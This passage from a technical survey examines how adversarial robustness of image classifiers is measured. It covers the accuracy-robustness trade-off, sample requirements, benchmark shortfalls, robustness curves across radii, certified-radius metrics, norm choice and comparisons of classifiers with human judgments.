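
| Images | Smallest distance, two training images with different labels | Smallest distance, test image to training image with another label | Largest r | Usual ε |
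|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.37 | 0.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.11 | 0.031 |
| SVHN | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.047 | 0.031 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.090 | 0.005 |

These distances exclude a few bad images. For example, one house-number photograph appears twice in SVHN, labelled once as a 1 and once as a 5, so no classifier can get both copies right. With those images excluded, the usual ε is below the largest r in every row, and on CIFAR-10 it is less than a third of that r.

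Yang and colleagues conclude from this that the trade-off isn't intrinsic to image classification. They also argue that the classes in Tsipras and colleagues' example aren't separated, because normal distributions extend without limit and the strong feature sometimes indicates the wrong class.

However, their measurement would not have revealed the problem, because distances between sampled inputs are large in high dimensions even when the classes overlap. Suppose we drew 50,000 inputs from the example with 10,000 weak features. Two random inputs almost always differ a lot in at least one feature, so the closest pair with different labels would almost certainly be more than 4 apart, over thirty times the 0.12 that the theorem requires at ε = 0.06. The sample would pass the test, although no classifier for the underlying task can have both 99% accuracy and more than 19% robust accuracy.

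The table does establish that some classifier is both accurate and robust on those particular images. Yang and colleagues confirmed this by training a network with access to the CIFAR-10 test set. Its accuracy was 100.00% without an attack and 99.99% under attack at 0.031, so an ordinary network design can represent such a classifier. They acknowledge that their measurements don't imply perfect scores on the underlying distribution, but they expect pairs of very close images from different classes to be too rare to matter.

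Prach and Lampert point out that human vision is usually accurate on these tasks and isn't affected by small changes, so a classifier can be both accurate and robust. This argument is persuasive for clear photographs, but less so for the last few percent of accuracy, where networks can do better than people and may be using patterns that people can't see.

### Why existence is not enough

Yang and colleagues' proof defines its classifier using every possible image of every class. A learning algorithm has only a sample of those images, and robustness can require a much larger sample than accuracy does.

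For example, suppose each input consists of 10,000 numbers. Number i is yθᵢ plus normal noise with standard deviation 5, where each θᵢ is +1 or −1 and the learner doesn't know which. The learner multiplies each training input by its label, averages the results, and uses the averages as weights w for a linear classifier. Its robust accuracy in the ℓ∞ norm is

Φ( (w·θ − ε‖w‖₁) / (5‖w‖₂) )

and setting ε = 0 gives its accuracy. With a single training example, accuracy is already above 99.9%, but robust accuracy at ε = 0.5 is below 0.1%. With five examples, robust accuracy is a little over half, and with ten it is above 99%.

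The extra examples matter because each weight learned from one example is θᵢ plus an error about five times the size of θᵢ. Those errors mostly cancel when the classifier adds up 10,000 terms. But an attacker uses the sign of each weight to choose which way to push the corresponding number, so larger weights help the attacker whether they are positive or negative, and the errors add up instead.

Schmidt and colleagues studied this kind of task in 2018. According to Prach and Lampert's summary, one training example can be enough for accuracy, but the number needed for robustness grows at least as fast as √d/log d, where d is the number of dimensions. With unlimited data, a learner can achieve both, so this task does not involve the conflict that Tsipras and colleagues describe.

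Prach and Lampert prove that the difference can be far larger. In their task, all but one of the numbers in an input are +1 or −1 at random, and a fixed rule assigns a label to each pattern of signs. The last number is tiny and has the same sign as the label. A classifier that reads only that number gets 100% accuracy. One that applies the rule to the other numbers' signs gets 100% robust accuracy at any ℓ2 radius below 1, because a change that small can't flip any of them. But the rule can be any function, so knowing one pattern's label doesn't help predict the others.

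With 50,000 training examples, the construction uses 22 signs, which form about 4.2 million patterns. The training set covers at most 1.2% of them. An attacker can set the tiny last number to zero, and the learner then has to guess the label of any pattern it hasn't seen. Its robust accuracy, averaged over all possible rules, is therefore at most 50.6%. Each extra sign doubles the number of examples needed.

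A matching result in the other direction shows that enough data can give high robust accuracy. If inputs lie between 0 and 1 in each of d dimensions and some classifier is perfectly robust at an ℓ∞ radius of δ, then 37 · ⌈1/δ⌉ᵈ examples are enough for 99% robust accuracy at δ/2, where ⌈1/δ⌉ is 1/δ rounded up. For CIFAR-10 with δ/2 = 8/255, that number has about 3,700 digits. It is only a sufficient number, and it allows for arbitrary labeling rules. Photographs are far more regular, so the true requirement is surely much smaller.

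To see whether CIFAR-10 resembles their task, Prach and Lampert split the images into principal components, which are 3,072 directions ordered by how much the images vary along them. They then trained networks on images rebuilt from only some of the components.

| Components kept | Share of total variation | Test accuracy, ordinary network |
|---|---|---|
| First 16 | about 72% | about 43% |
| All but the first 512 | about 2% | about 85% |
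| Last 1,024 | 0.02% | about 39% |

Faint patterns therefore carry a lot of information about the label, while the strongest ones are hard to generalise from. An ordinary network reached at least 99% training accuracy on the first 16 components. When the researchers kept the first 16 components and everything after the 512th, ordinary training gave 86% test accuracy, but robust training gave only 35% robust accuracy. Like the task in the theorem, these images combine strong features that are hard to learn from with faint ones that a robust classifier can't use.

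In networks with 1-Lipschitz layers, which make certificates easy to compute, each doubling of the CIFAR-10 training set added about 5 percentage points of certified accuracy at an ℓ2 radius of 36/255. More computation with the same data helped much less. Neither the size nor the design of the networks was the obstacle. They could fit the training images almost perfectly and with certificates, and the same design reached either 93.2% accuracy or 61.7% certified accuracy, depending on the loss used in training.

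Yang and colleagues found the same problem with adversarial training. Their adversarially trained network kept 93.45% accuracy on CIFAR-10 training images under PGD but only 43.51% on test images. Part of that gap comes from the training method, not the amount of data. They took TRADES, the method whose loss penalises changes of output within the ball, and added dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training. In one setting on SVHN, accuracy rose from 91.85% to 94.10% and accuracy under PGD rose from 54.37% to 62.41%. Because both scores rose, the original network cannot have been at the limit of what is possible.

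### What present methods lose

The loss of accuracy is easiest to see when only the training changes. Tsipras and colleagues trained the same design on CIFAR-10 in several ways. Ordinary training gave 92.20% accuracy. For the other networks, they used the same ℓ∞ radius in training and testing, and attacked either all or half of the images in each training batch. Robust accuracy here means accuracy under PGD.

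| Radius | Accuracy, all attacked | Robust accuracy, all attacked | Accuracy, half attacked | Robust accuracy, half attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 89.64% | 69.92% | 90.13% | 69.10% |
| 4/255 | 86.54% | 57.79% | 88.27% | 55.60% |
| 8/255 | 79.57% | 41.93% | 84.72% | 37.56% |

A larger radius reduces accuracy more, and leaving half the images unaltered recovers some accuracy but reduces robustness. On MNIST, where the classes are easy to tell apart, adversarial training at a radius of 0.1 did not reduce accuracy, which was 99.36%, compared with 99.31% for ordinary training.

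Tsipras and colleagues also found that adversarial training can raise accuracy when there are few training images, most clearly on MNIST, but lowers it when there are many. They take this as a sign that accuracy and robustness really do conflict. Their result shows that adding data need not close the accuracy gap, at least up to the size of the standard training sets. Later networks have used far larger sets, and the extra images have raised both accuracy and robustness.

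Bunzel measured how far 186 robust networks from four RobustBench rankings fall short of ordinary networks in accuracy. The result depends heavily on which ordinary network is used for comparison. The table gives the average shortfall in percentage points, first against the most accurate classifier on a public leaderboard and then against an ordinary network of the same or a similar design. The last column uses only exact design matches, with their number in brackets.

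| Ranking | Robust networks | Mean accuracy | Behind the best | Behind a similar design | Behind the exact design |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 98 | 87.49% | 12.01 | 7.59 | 7.92 (41) |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2, 0.5 | 20 | 91.79% | 7.71 | 3.50 | 4.04 (9) |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 38 | 66.61% | 29.47 | 17.47 | 13.96 (10) |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞, 4/255 | 30 | 73.12% | 17.88 | 8.52 | 8.52 (30) |

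The best ordinary classifier is a poor baseline for measuring how much robust training lowers accuracy, because it may also have a better design or more training data. That baseline does suit a buyer choosing between the best ordinary product and a robust one. Comparing networks of the same design comes closer to isolating the effect of robust training, but some designs have no published accuracy for ordinary training. Bunzel therefore used a related design for 94 of the 184 matched networks, such as a WideResNet-40-8 in place of the larger WideResNet-70-16.

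On CIFAR-100, this substitution seems to have gone wrong. Bunzel puts the most robust network, with an accuracy of 75.13%, 20.21 points behind its stand-in. That implies an ordinary accuracy of 95.34%, which is the figure given for the same stand-in on CIFAR-10, where the task is much easier. An ordinary WideResNet-28-10 has an accuracy of 80.75% on CIFAR-100, and against that the gap would be under 6 points. The average of 17.47 is therefore probably too high, and the 13.96 from exact matches is safer, although it rests on only ten networks. (Some figure captions in *VanillaBench* also contradict its tables. One says that no robust CIFAR-10 network exceeds 64% accuracy, which is far below the average in the table.)

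Even an exact match doesn't hold everything else fixed. Some robust networks were trained on millions of extra images that the ordinary ones didn't have, which makes the loss of accuracy look smaller than it is. The ImageNet baselines use an older training recipe, which has the same effect. The measured loss also depends on the source of the baseline. Bunzel gives an ordinary WideResNet-28-10 an accuracy of 96.0% on CIFAR-10, while the one on RobustBench has 94.78%.

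The averages also give old and weak networks the same weight as the best ones. The least accurate on CIFAR-10 is the five-layer network with certificates, at 44.73%. The ten most robust CIFAR-10 networks in the ℓ∞ ranking average 93.65% accuracy, about 6 points above the average for the whole ranking.

In the ℓ2 ranking, a network can be robust and lose almost no accuracy. The most robust network there has an accuracy of 95.51%, slightly above its stand-in's 95.34% but 4 points below that of the best ordinary classifier. Its accuracy under AutoAttack is 87.28%, which may be too high because the network uses MeanSparse, and stronger attacks have lowered the scores of other MeanSparse networks.

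### Combining two networks

If one network is accurate and another is robust, a system can use both. A mixed classifier runs an ordinary network g and a robust network h on the same image and averages their probabilities for each class j:

(1 − α) · g_j(x) + α · h_j(x)

Suppose the robust network h gives the same class a probability at least m higher than any other throughout the ball. The ordinary network can give another class a probability at most 1 higher, so the mixture's lead for h's class is at least αm − (1 − α), which is positive if m > (1 − α)/α. With α = 0.6, the mixture's label is therefore constant throughout the ball if m is more than two thirds, however much an attacker changes the ordinary network's output.

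When the robust network's confidence is lower, the ordinary network can change the answer. This is useful if the robust network's confidence tends to be high when it is right and low when it is wrong. An image that the robust network gets wrong doesn't count toward robust accuracy, so letting the ordinary network correct it raises accuracy without lowering robust accuracy. But the correction may lower the epsilon-robustness score, because it can replace a stable wrong answer with a right one that a small change would flip.

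MixedNUTS, which Bai and colleagues published in 2024, transforms the outputs nonlinearly before mixing them and needs no further training. RobustBench lists it with an accuracy of 95.19% and a robust accuracy of 69.71% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. The single network from *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* has 93.25% and 70.69%. The mixture is about 2 points more accurate and has about 1 point less robust accuracy. This is a better tradeoff than in Tsipras and colleagues' experiments, where a gain of 5 points in accuracy came with a loss of more than 4 points in robustness.

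Combining two networks can't remove a real conflict between robustness and accuracy, because the theorem of Tsipras and colleagues covers every classifier, including mixtures. In their example, an attacked input looks exactly like an ordinary input whose strong feature is wrong, so a mixture has no basis for choosing when to rely on the weak features. MixedNUTS has the smallest shortfall of the 98 networks in Bunzel's ℓ∞ ranking for CIFAR-10, but is still more than 4 points less accurate than the best ordinary classifier.

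## What do epsilon and the norm leave out?

Robust accuracy (RA) at one radius is one point on a curve. At ε = 0, RA equals the accuracy A. As ε grows, the balls expand, so RA can fall but never rise. *Adversarial Robustness Curves* (2019) proposes treating robustness as the whole curve rather than its value at a single radius. *Improved robustness to adversarial examples using Lipschitz regularization of the loss* (2018) plots one minus RA, which is the share of test inputs misclassified under an attack of size ε.

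The epsilon-robustness score R also has a curve, which starts at 100%. The gap between R and RA is the share of inputs with stable but wrong answers. It equals 1 − A at ε = 0 and can only shrink as ε grows.

### Curves that cross

The ranking of two classifiers by robust accuracy can reverse several times as ε grows. For example, suppose nine inputs lie on a number line. Five are negative, with one at −11, two at −13 and two at −15. Four are positive, with two at 12 and two at 14. One classifier switches from "negative" to "positive" at −10 and the other at 10, so both label all nine correctly. The first classifier's boundary is close to the negative inputs, and it stops being robust on them as ε reaches 1, 3 and 5. The second stops being robust on the positive inputs as ε reaches 2 and 4.

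| Inputs still correct over the whole ball | ε = 1.5 | ε = 2.5 | ε = 3.5 | ε = 4.5 | ε = 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary at −10 | 8 | 8 | 6 | 6 | 4 |
| Boundary at 10 | 9 | 7 | 7 | 5 | 5 |

*How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* (Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert, 2020) uses a construction like this to prove that, for any two finite lists of radii with none in common, there are a data set and two classifiers such that one classifier is more robust at every radius on the first list and the other is more robust at every radius on the second.

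They also found crossings in real networks when they ran PGD on five small CIFAR-10 networks with the same design but different training. The figures are robust accuracies in the ℓ∞ norm.

| Training | 1/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40% | 1% | 0% |
| Adversarial training | 62% | 32% | 8% |
| Provable robust loss | 57% | 43% | 27% |
| Wide margins plus adversarial training | 58% | 37% | 16% |
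| Wide margins in several norms | 46% | 26% | 9% |

The adversarially trained network is the most robust of the five at 1/255 and the least robust of the four defended ones at 8/255. The robust accuracies are upper bounds from PGD with a software package's standard settings, so a stronger attack could change the epsilons at which the ranking changes. It might erase the 5-point lead over the provable-loss network at 1/255. The 19-point deficit at 8/255 is more likely to hold, since a stronger attack would have to remove more than two thirds of the provable-loss network's 27% to cancel it.

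Some crossings matter less because they happen only at large radii. Dong, Fu and colleagues found in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness on Image Classification* that a TRADES network beat Madry and colleagues' adversarially trained one at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.05 but lost to it at 0.15, which is about 38 brightness levels. Someone who cares only about changes up to 8/255 can ignore that crossing, but they can't tell from a single score where the crossings are.

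Risse and colleagues reviewed 22 robustness papers from three major conferences in 2019 and 2020 and found that 12 reported only one radius, while 5 examined a full range. A curve of robustness across radii can also show that a network has fitted its training radius too closely. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, one training method produced curves that bent at roughly the radius used in training. Risse and colleagues suggest that training may have moved the boundary only just past that radius.

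On ImageNet, all ten networks that Scionis and colleagues tested in the ℓ∞ norm moved by at least two places in the ranking as ε varied. They propose the Defense Optimality Index, which ranks networks without a chosen radius. They take the highest robust accuracy of any tested network at each ε, and the index measures how far a network falls short of this best curve over the whole range. This is fairer than picking one radius, but the index is still a single number, so two networks whose curves cross can get the same score. The best curve also depends on which networks are compared, so adding one can change the others' scores.

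### Average distances

Another way to avoid choosing ε is to average distances. Let r(x) be the distance from x to the nearest input with a wrong label, or 0 if the classifier gets x itself wrong. Each input counts toward RA for as long as ε is below r(x), so it adds r(x)/n to the area under the curve. The area is therefore the average distance:

∫ RA(ε) dε = (1/n) Σ r(xᵢ)

An average distance can be large because a few inputs have enormous distances. Papers on randomized smoothing often report the average certified radius, counting misclassified inputs as 0. Sun, Mao and colleagues (2024), in *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing*, show how misleading this average can be. Suppose a test set has two equally common classes and the noise has σ = 1. One classifier gives every input the same label. Another is right about every input and gives the correct label to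 90% of each input's noisy copies. Because certified radii grow with the number of noisy copies sampled, the first classifier will have the higher average if enough copies are used, even though it misclassifies half the inputs.

| Noisy copies per input | Average radius, always the same answer | Average radius, right about every input |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.565 | 0.544 |
| 100 | 0.750 | 0.756 |
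| 200 | 0.913 | 0.909 |
| 100,000 | about 1.9 | below 1.28 |

With the usual 100,000 copies, the constant classifier scores much higher, even though it is wrong half the time. The curves are much more informative. They show that the constant classifier's certified accuracy is 50% out to a radius of about 3.8, while the other's is 100% until nearly 1.28 and zero beyond.

The certified radius grows faster and faster as p, the winning label's share of the noisy copies, approaches 1. Raising p from 0.99 to 0.999 on an easy input adds roughly as much to the average certified radius as raising it from 0 to 0.76 on a hard one. Sun and colleagues found that training methods with high average radii did worse on hard CIFAR-10 images than simple training on noisy images. When they modified the simple method to discard hard images and concentrate on easy ones, it reached the highest average radius published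 for CIFAR-10. In their survey, seven of the ten papers that introduced a customised network and claimed a new record relied on this average alone.

*Towards an intrinsic definition of robustness for a classifier* (Giraudon, Gripon and colleagues, 2020) calls the average distance from test inputs to the classifier's boundary a statistically weak measure, because it depends on how many easy and hard inputs the test set happens to contain. Even an ideal classifier has some inputs close to its boundary, such as photographs that people find hard to label. The smallest distance in the test set is worse, because one misclassified input makes it zero.

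An unrepresentative test set also distorts accuracy, and random sampling is a remedy for both measures. But the average distance is more sensitive to the choice of inputs, because one easy input can add far more to it than one hard input, whereas each counts equally toward accuracy.

Their remedy is to divide each distance by −log(e^ℓ − 1), where ℓ is the loss, as a measure of how easy the input is. This works exactly for two-class logistic regression, which is a linear classifier with weights β. If the score in favour of the true label is s, the loss is ℓ = log(1 + e^−s), so the measure equals s. The ℓ2 distance to the boundary is s/‖β‖, so the division gives 1/‖β‖ for every correctly classified input, and the result doesn't depend on which of these inputs are in the sample. For deep networks, Giraudon and colleagues rely on experiments suggesting that distance grows roughly in line with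 the same function of the loss.

The corrected score also has a flaw. Multiplying all the weights of the linear classifier by ten doesn't change its labels or any input's distance from the decision boundary, but it cuts 1/‖β‖ to a tenth. A classifier can therefore look ten times less robust just because it is more confident.

The median distance is less sensitive to extremes, but it is also just one point on the RA curve, the radius at which RA falls to 50%. In tests by Dong and colleagues with an attack similar to PGD, two defended CIFAR-10 networks had the same median ℓ∞ distance, 0.008, but at a radius of 8/255 one kept 3.2% accuracy and the other 12.2%.

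### What the norm decides

The usual balls for CIFAR-10 contain very different images depending on the norm. Besides ℓ∞ and ℓ2, researchers use the ℓ1 norm, which is the sum of the absolute changes. The table gives the size of three changes in each norm, with colour values from 0 to 1.

| Change to the image | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | ℓ1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 3,072 values by 8/255 | 0.031 | 1.74 | 96.4 |
| One value by 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
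| Twelve values by 1 | 1 | 3.46 | 12 |
| Usual radius | 0.031 | 0.5 | 12 |

The first change is at a corner of the ℓ∞ ball and far outside the ℓ2 and ℓ1 balls. The ℓ2 and ℓ1 balls both contain the second change, although it moves one value sixteen times as far as the ℓ∞ ball allows. The third change moves twelve colour values from one end of their range to the other, and only the ℓ1 ball contains it.

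Changing the norm can reverse a ranking of linear classifiers. Risse and colleagues derive the distance to the boundary for a linear classifier with weights w and score s as |s| divided by ‖w‖₁ in the ℓ∞ norm, by ‖w‖₂ in the ℓ2 norm, and by the largest absolute weight in the ℓ1 norm. The earlier task has 10,000 weak features, each with mean 0.03y, and one strong feature that equals +1 or −1. A classifier that adds up the weak features has a typical score of 300.

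| Distance from a typical input to the boundary | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | ℓ1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of the weak features | 0.03 | 3 | 300 |
| Strong feature only | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The strong feature gives the more robust classifier in ℓ∞, where an attacker can change every feature a little. In ℓ2 and ℓ1 the sum is harder to fool, because an attacker has to change thousands of features and each change counts toward epsilon.

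In real networks, robustness in one norm carries over to some norms but not others. In *Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single ℓ_p-Threat Models via Quick Fine-Tuning*, Croce and Hein (2021) tested a ResNet-18 trained adversarially in ℓ∞ on CIFAR-10. They then trained it for three more passes through the data, switching between ℓ∞ and ℓ1 attacks. The last column is the share of images that survived attacks in all three norms.

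| Network | Accuracy | ℓ∞, 8/255 | ℓ2, 0.5 | ℓ1, 12 | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained in ℓ∞ | 83.7% | 48.1% | 59.8% | 7.7% | 7.7% |
| After training in ℓ∞ and ℓ1 | 82.7% | 44.3% | 68.1% | 48.7% | 42.2% |

The original network was fairly robust in ℓ2, though it had never met an ℓ2 attack, and had almost no robustness in ℓ1. Dong and colleagues likewise found that ℓ∞ training helps in ℓ2. (The 59.8% doesn't mean that the original network is more robust in ℓ2 than in ℓ∞. The radii measure different things, and a larger ℓ2 radius would give a lower figure.)

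The extra training raised ℓ2 robustness by 8 points without using ℓ2 attacks. Croce and Hein explain this with geometry. Stability in the ℓ∞ and ℓ1 balls guarantees little in ℓ2 for an arbitrary classifier. An image with one value changed by just over 8 levels and all the others by about one level can lie outside both balls, although its ℓ2 distance from the original is only 0.22. But a linear classifier that is stable at two points is also stable everywhere on the line between them, so its guarantee covers every mixture of changes from the two balls. By Croce and Hein's formula, these mixtures include an ℓ2 ball of radius 0.61. ReLU networks are linear in pieces, so Croce and Hein conjecture that the result approximately holds for them.

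Robustness in all these norms still doesn't cover many changes that people barely notice. Shifting a photograph sideways by one pixel can change the pixel values along a sharp edge by nearly their full range. *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (2019) tested networks against a wider set of attacks, including elastic ones that warp the picture, and reports that defences trained against ℓ∞ attacks failed to generalise to them. Training against ℓ∞ and ℓ2 attacks together added little. According to Scionis and colleagues, existing benchmarks also omit sparse changes, which alter only a few values.

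### When the label ought to change

A classifier can also be too stable. If pixel values range from 0 to 1, every image is within an ℓ∞ distance of 0.5 of a uniform mid-grey image. A classifier that is locally constant around every test image at ε = 0.5 must therefore give them all the grey image's label. CIFAR-10 has ten equally common classes, so robust accuracy at this radius can't exceed 10%, and a classifier can reach 10% by giving every image the same label.

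The radius at which stability becomes a mistake depends on the data. Risse and colleagues measured ℓ∞ distances between images of different classes in several data sets. Two German traffic signs of different types were 0.07 apart, while the closest MNIST digits in their sample were 0.88 apart. With a radius of 0.3, a common choice for MNIST, the ball around one traffic sign can contain a sign of a different type, and giving both the same label would be an error. Researchers call this excessive invariance, a problem associated especially with work by Jacobsen and colleagues in 2019 and Tramèr and colleagues in 2020. Diochnos and colleagues' error-region definition would count it as a mistake, even though it raises R.

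*Measuring Adversarial Robustness Using a Voronoi-Epsilon Adversary* (Kim, Parviainen and Malde, 2020) illustrates the problem with two points in a plane, (1, 1) in class A and (2, 1) in class B. At an ℓ2 radius of 1, each point lies in the other's ball. A classifier that assigns class A to the whole ball around (1, 1) therefore misclassifies (2, 1), so the usual definition forces a choice between accuracy and robust accuracy.

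They propose shrinking the balls where they overlap. The Voronoi cell of a data point is the region closer to that point than to any other data point. For each input x, Voronoi-epsilon accuracy requires the correct label at every point that lies in both the ε-ball around x and the Voronoi cell of x. In the example, the cells meet halfway, at a first coordinate of 1.5, so a classifier that switches labels there has perfect Voronoi-epsilon accuracy at any radius. If ε is below half the smallest distance between data points, no ball reaches the edge of its cell and the measure equals ordinary robust accuracy.

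As ε grows, the regions fill almost the whole space. Kim and colleagues prove that the best possible classifier is then the nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each point the label of the closest data point, and that any other optimal classifier must agree with it except on the edges of the cells. This exposes the weakness of the proposal. At large radii, the measure tests agreement with nearest neighbours, but the true label need not change halfway between two data points. The photograph closest to an image in pixel distance may share its background rather than its object.

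The measure is also defined only for a fixed set of data points. Adding an image changes the cells around it, and the theorem does not cover new inputs. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that they do not address generalisation. At an epsilon of 8/255 on CIFAR-10, where images with different labels are much further apart than that, the proposal hardly changes the score.

### Images that divide robust networks

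Robust accuracy tests a network only inside the balls around test images. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, looked elsewhere, and compared networks with people. They used four ImageNet networks trained adversarially at an ℓ∞ radius of 4/255, with robust accuracies between 42.2% and 62.3% under AutoAttack. They made their images as follows:

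1. Choose two of the networks and give each a different target class from a list of eight, such as "lion" for one and "race car" for the other.
2. Search the inputs of BigGAN, a network that generates pictures, for an image that each classifier confidently assigns to its own target class.
3. Repeat the search from eight random starting points and keep the three images that divide the classifiers most sharply, running more searches if fewer than three qualify.

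With six pairs of networks and 56 ordered pairs of classes, this gave 1,008 images. Sixty people then chose between the two target classes, and ten people judged each image.

On images designed to make two networks disagree, each network matched people's choices 48.6% to 51.3% of the time. The majority label from the other people who saw the same image matched those choices 85.0% to 86.8% of the time. Even on images that all ten people labelled the same way, the networks agreed with them only 45.3% to 54.5% of the time.

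When two networks give opposite answers and a person must pick one, the person agrees with exactly one network, so the design fixes the average agreement at 50%. The four published figures do average 50.0%, but each network's own figure can vary. When Reznik and colleagues simulated people whose choices followed one network's probabilities, that network scored between 85.5% and 87.9%. So the experiment could have picked out a network that categorised like a person, with the others scoring lower, but it found none among these four.

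The search selected images on which robust networks and people disagree, so the images can't show how often the two disagree about ordinary photographs. The experiment included no ordinarily trained networks, so it doesn't show that robust training made the disagreement worse. The images also aren't evidence against the networks' robustness scores, because the search was not confined to the balls around real photographs.

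Reznik and colleagues reduced the effect of selection by testing networks on images designed to divide other networks. The four original networks agreed with people 64.6% to 72.0% of the time. Another seventeen robust networks from RobustBench, which were not used to make the images, averaged 67.3%, while pairs of people agreed 81.3% of the time. This 14-point gap is better evidence of a general difference, although the images were still chosen because some robust networks disagree about them. Among the seventeen, networks with higher accuracy under PGD did not agree more closely with people, but a modest relationship could easily go undetected in so small a sample.

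### What a report should state

A robustness figure is usable only if readers can tell what it measures and how far to trust it. Scionis and colleagues note that guidelines have long recommended publishing the whole curve, yet benchmarks still test at one radius. A usable report gives:

- the norm and ε, with the scale of the input values, since 8 and 8/255 can be the same radius
- accuracy A, without which a constant classifier can look perfect
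- whether the robustness figure is R or RA, and for R, whether the attack also covered misclassified inputs
- the attack and its settings, with the result labelled as an upper bound
- the certified share as a lower bound, or a statement that there are no certificates
- the number of test inputs and how the evaluator chose them
- the curve from ε = 0 to the radius where robust accuracy reaches zero, with the same two bounds where possible
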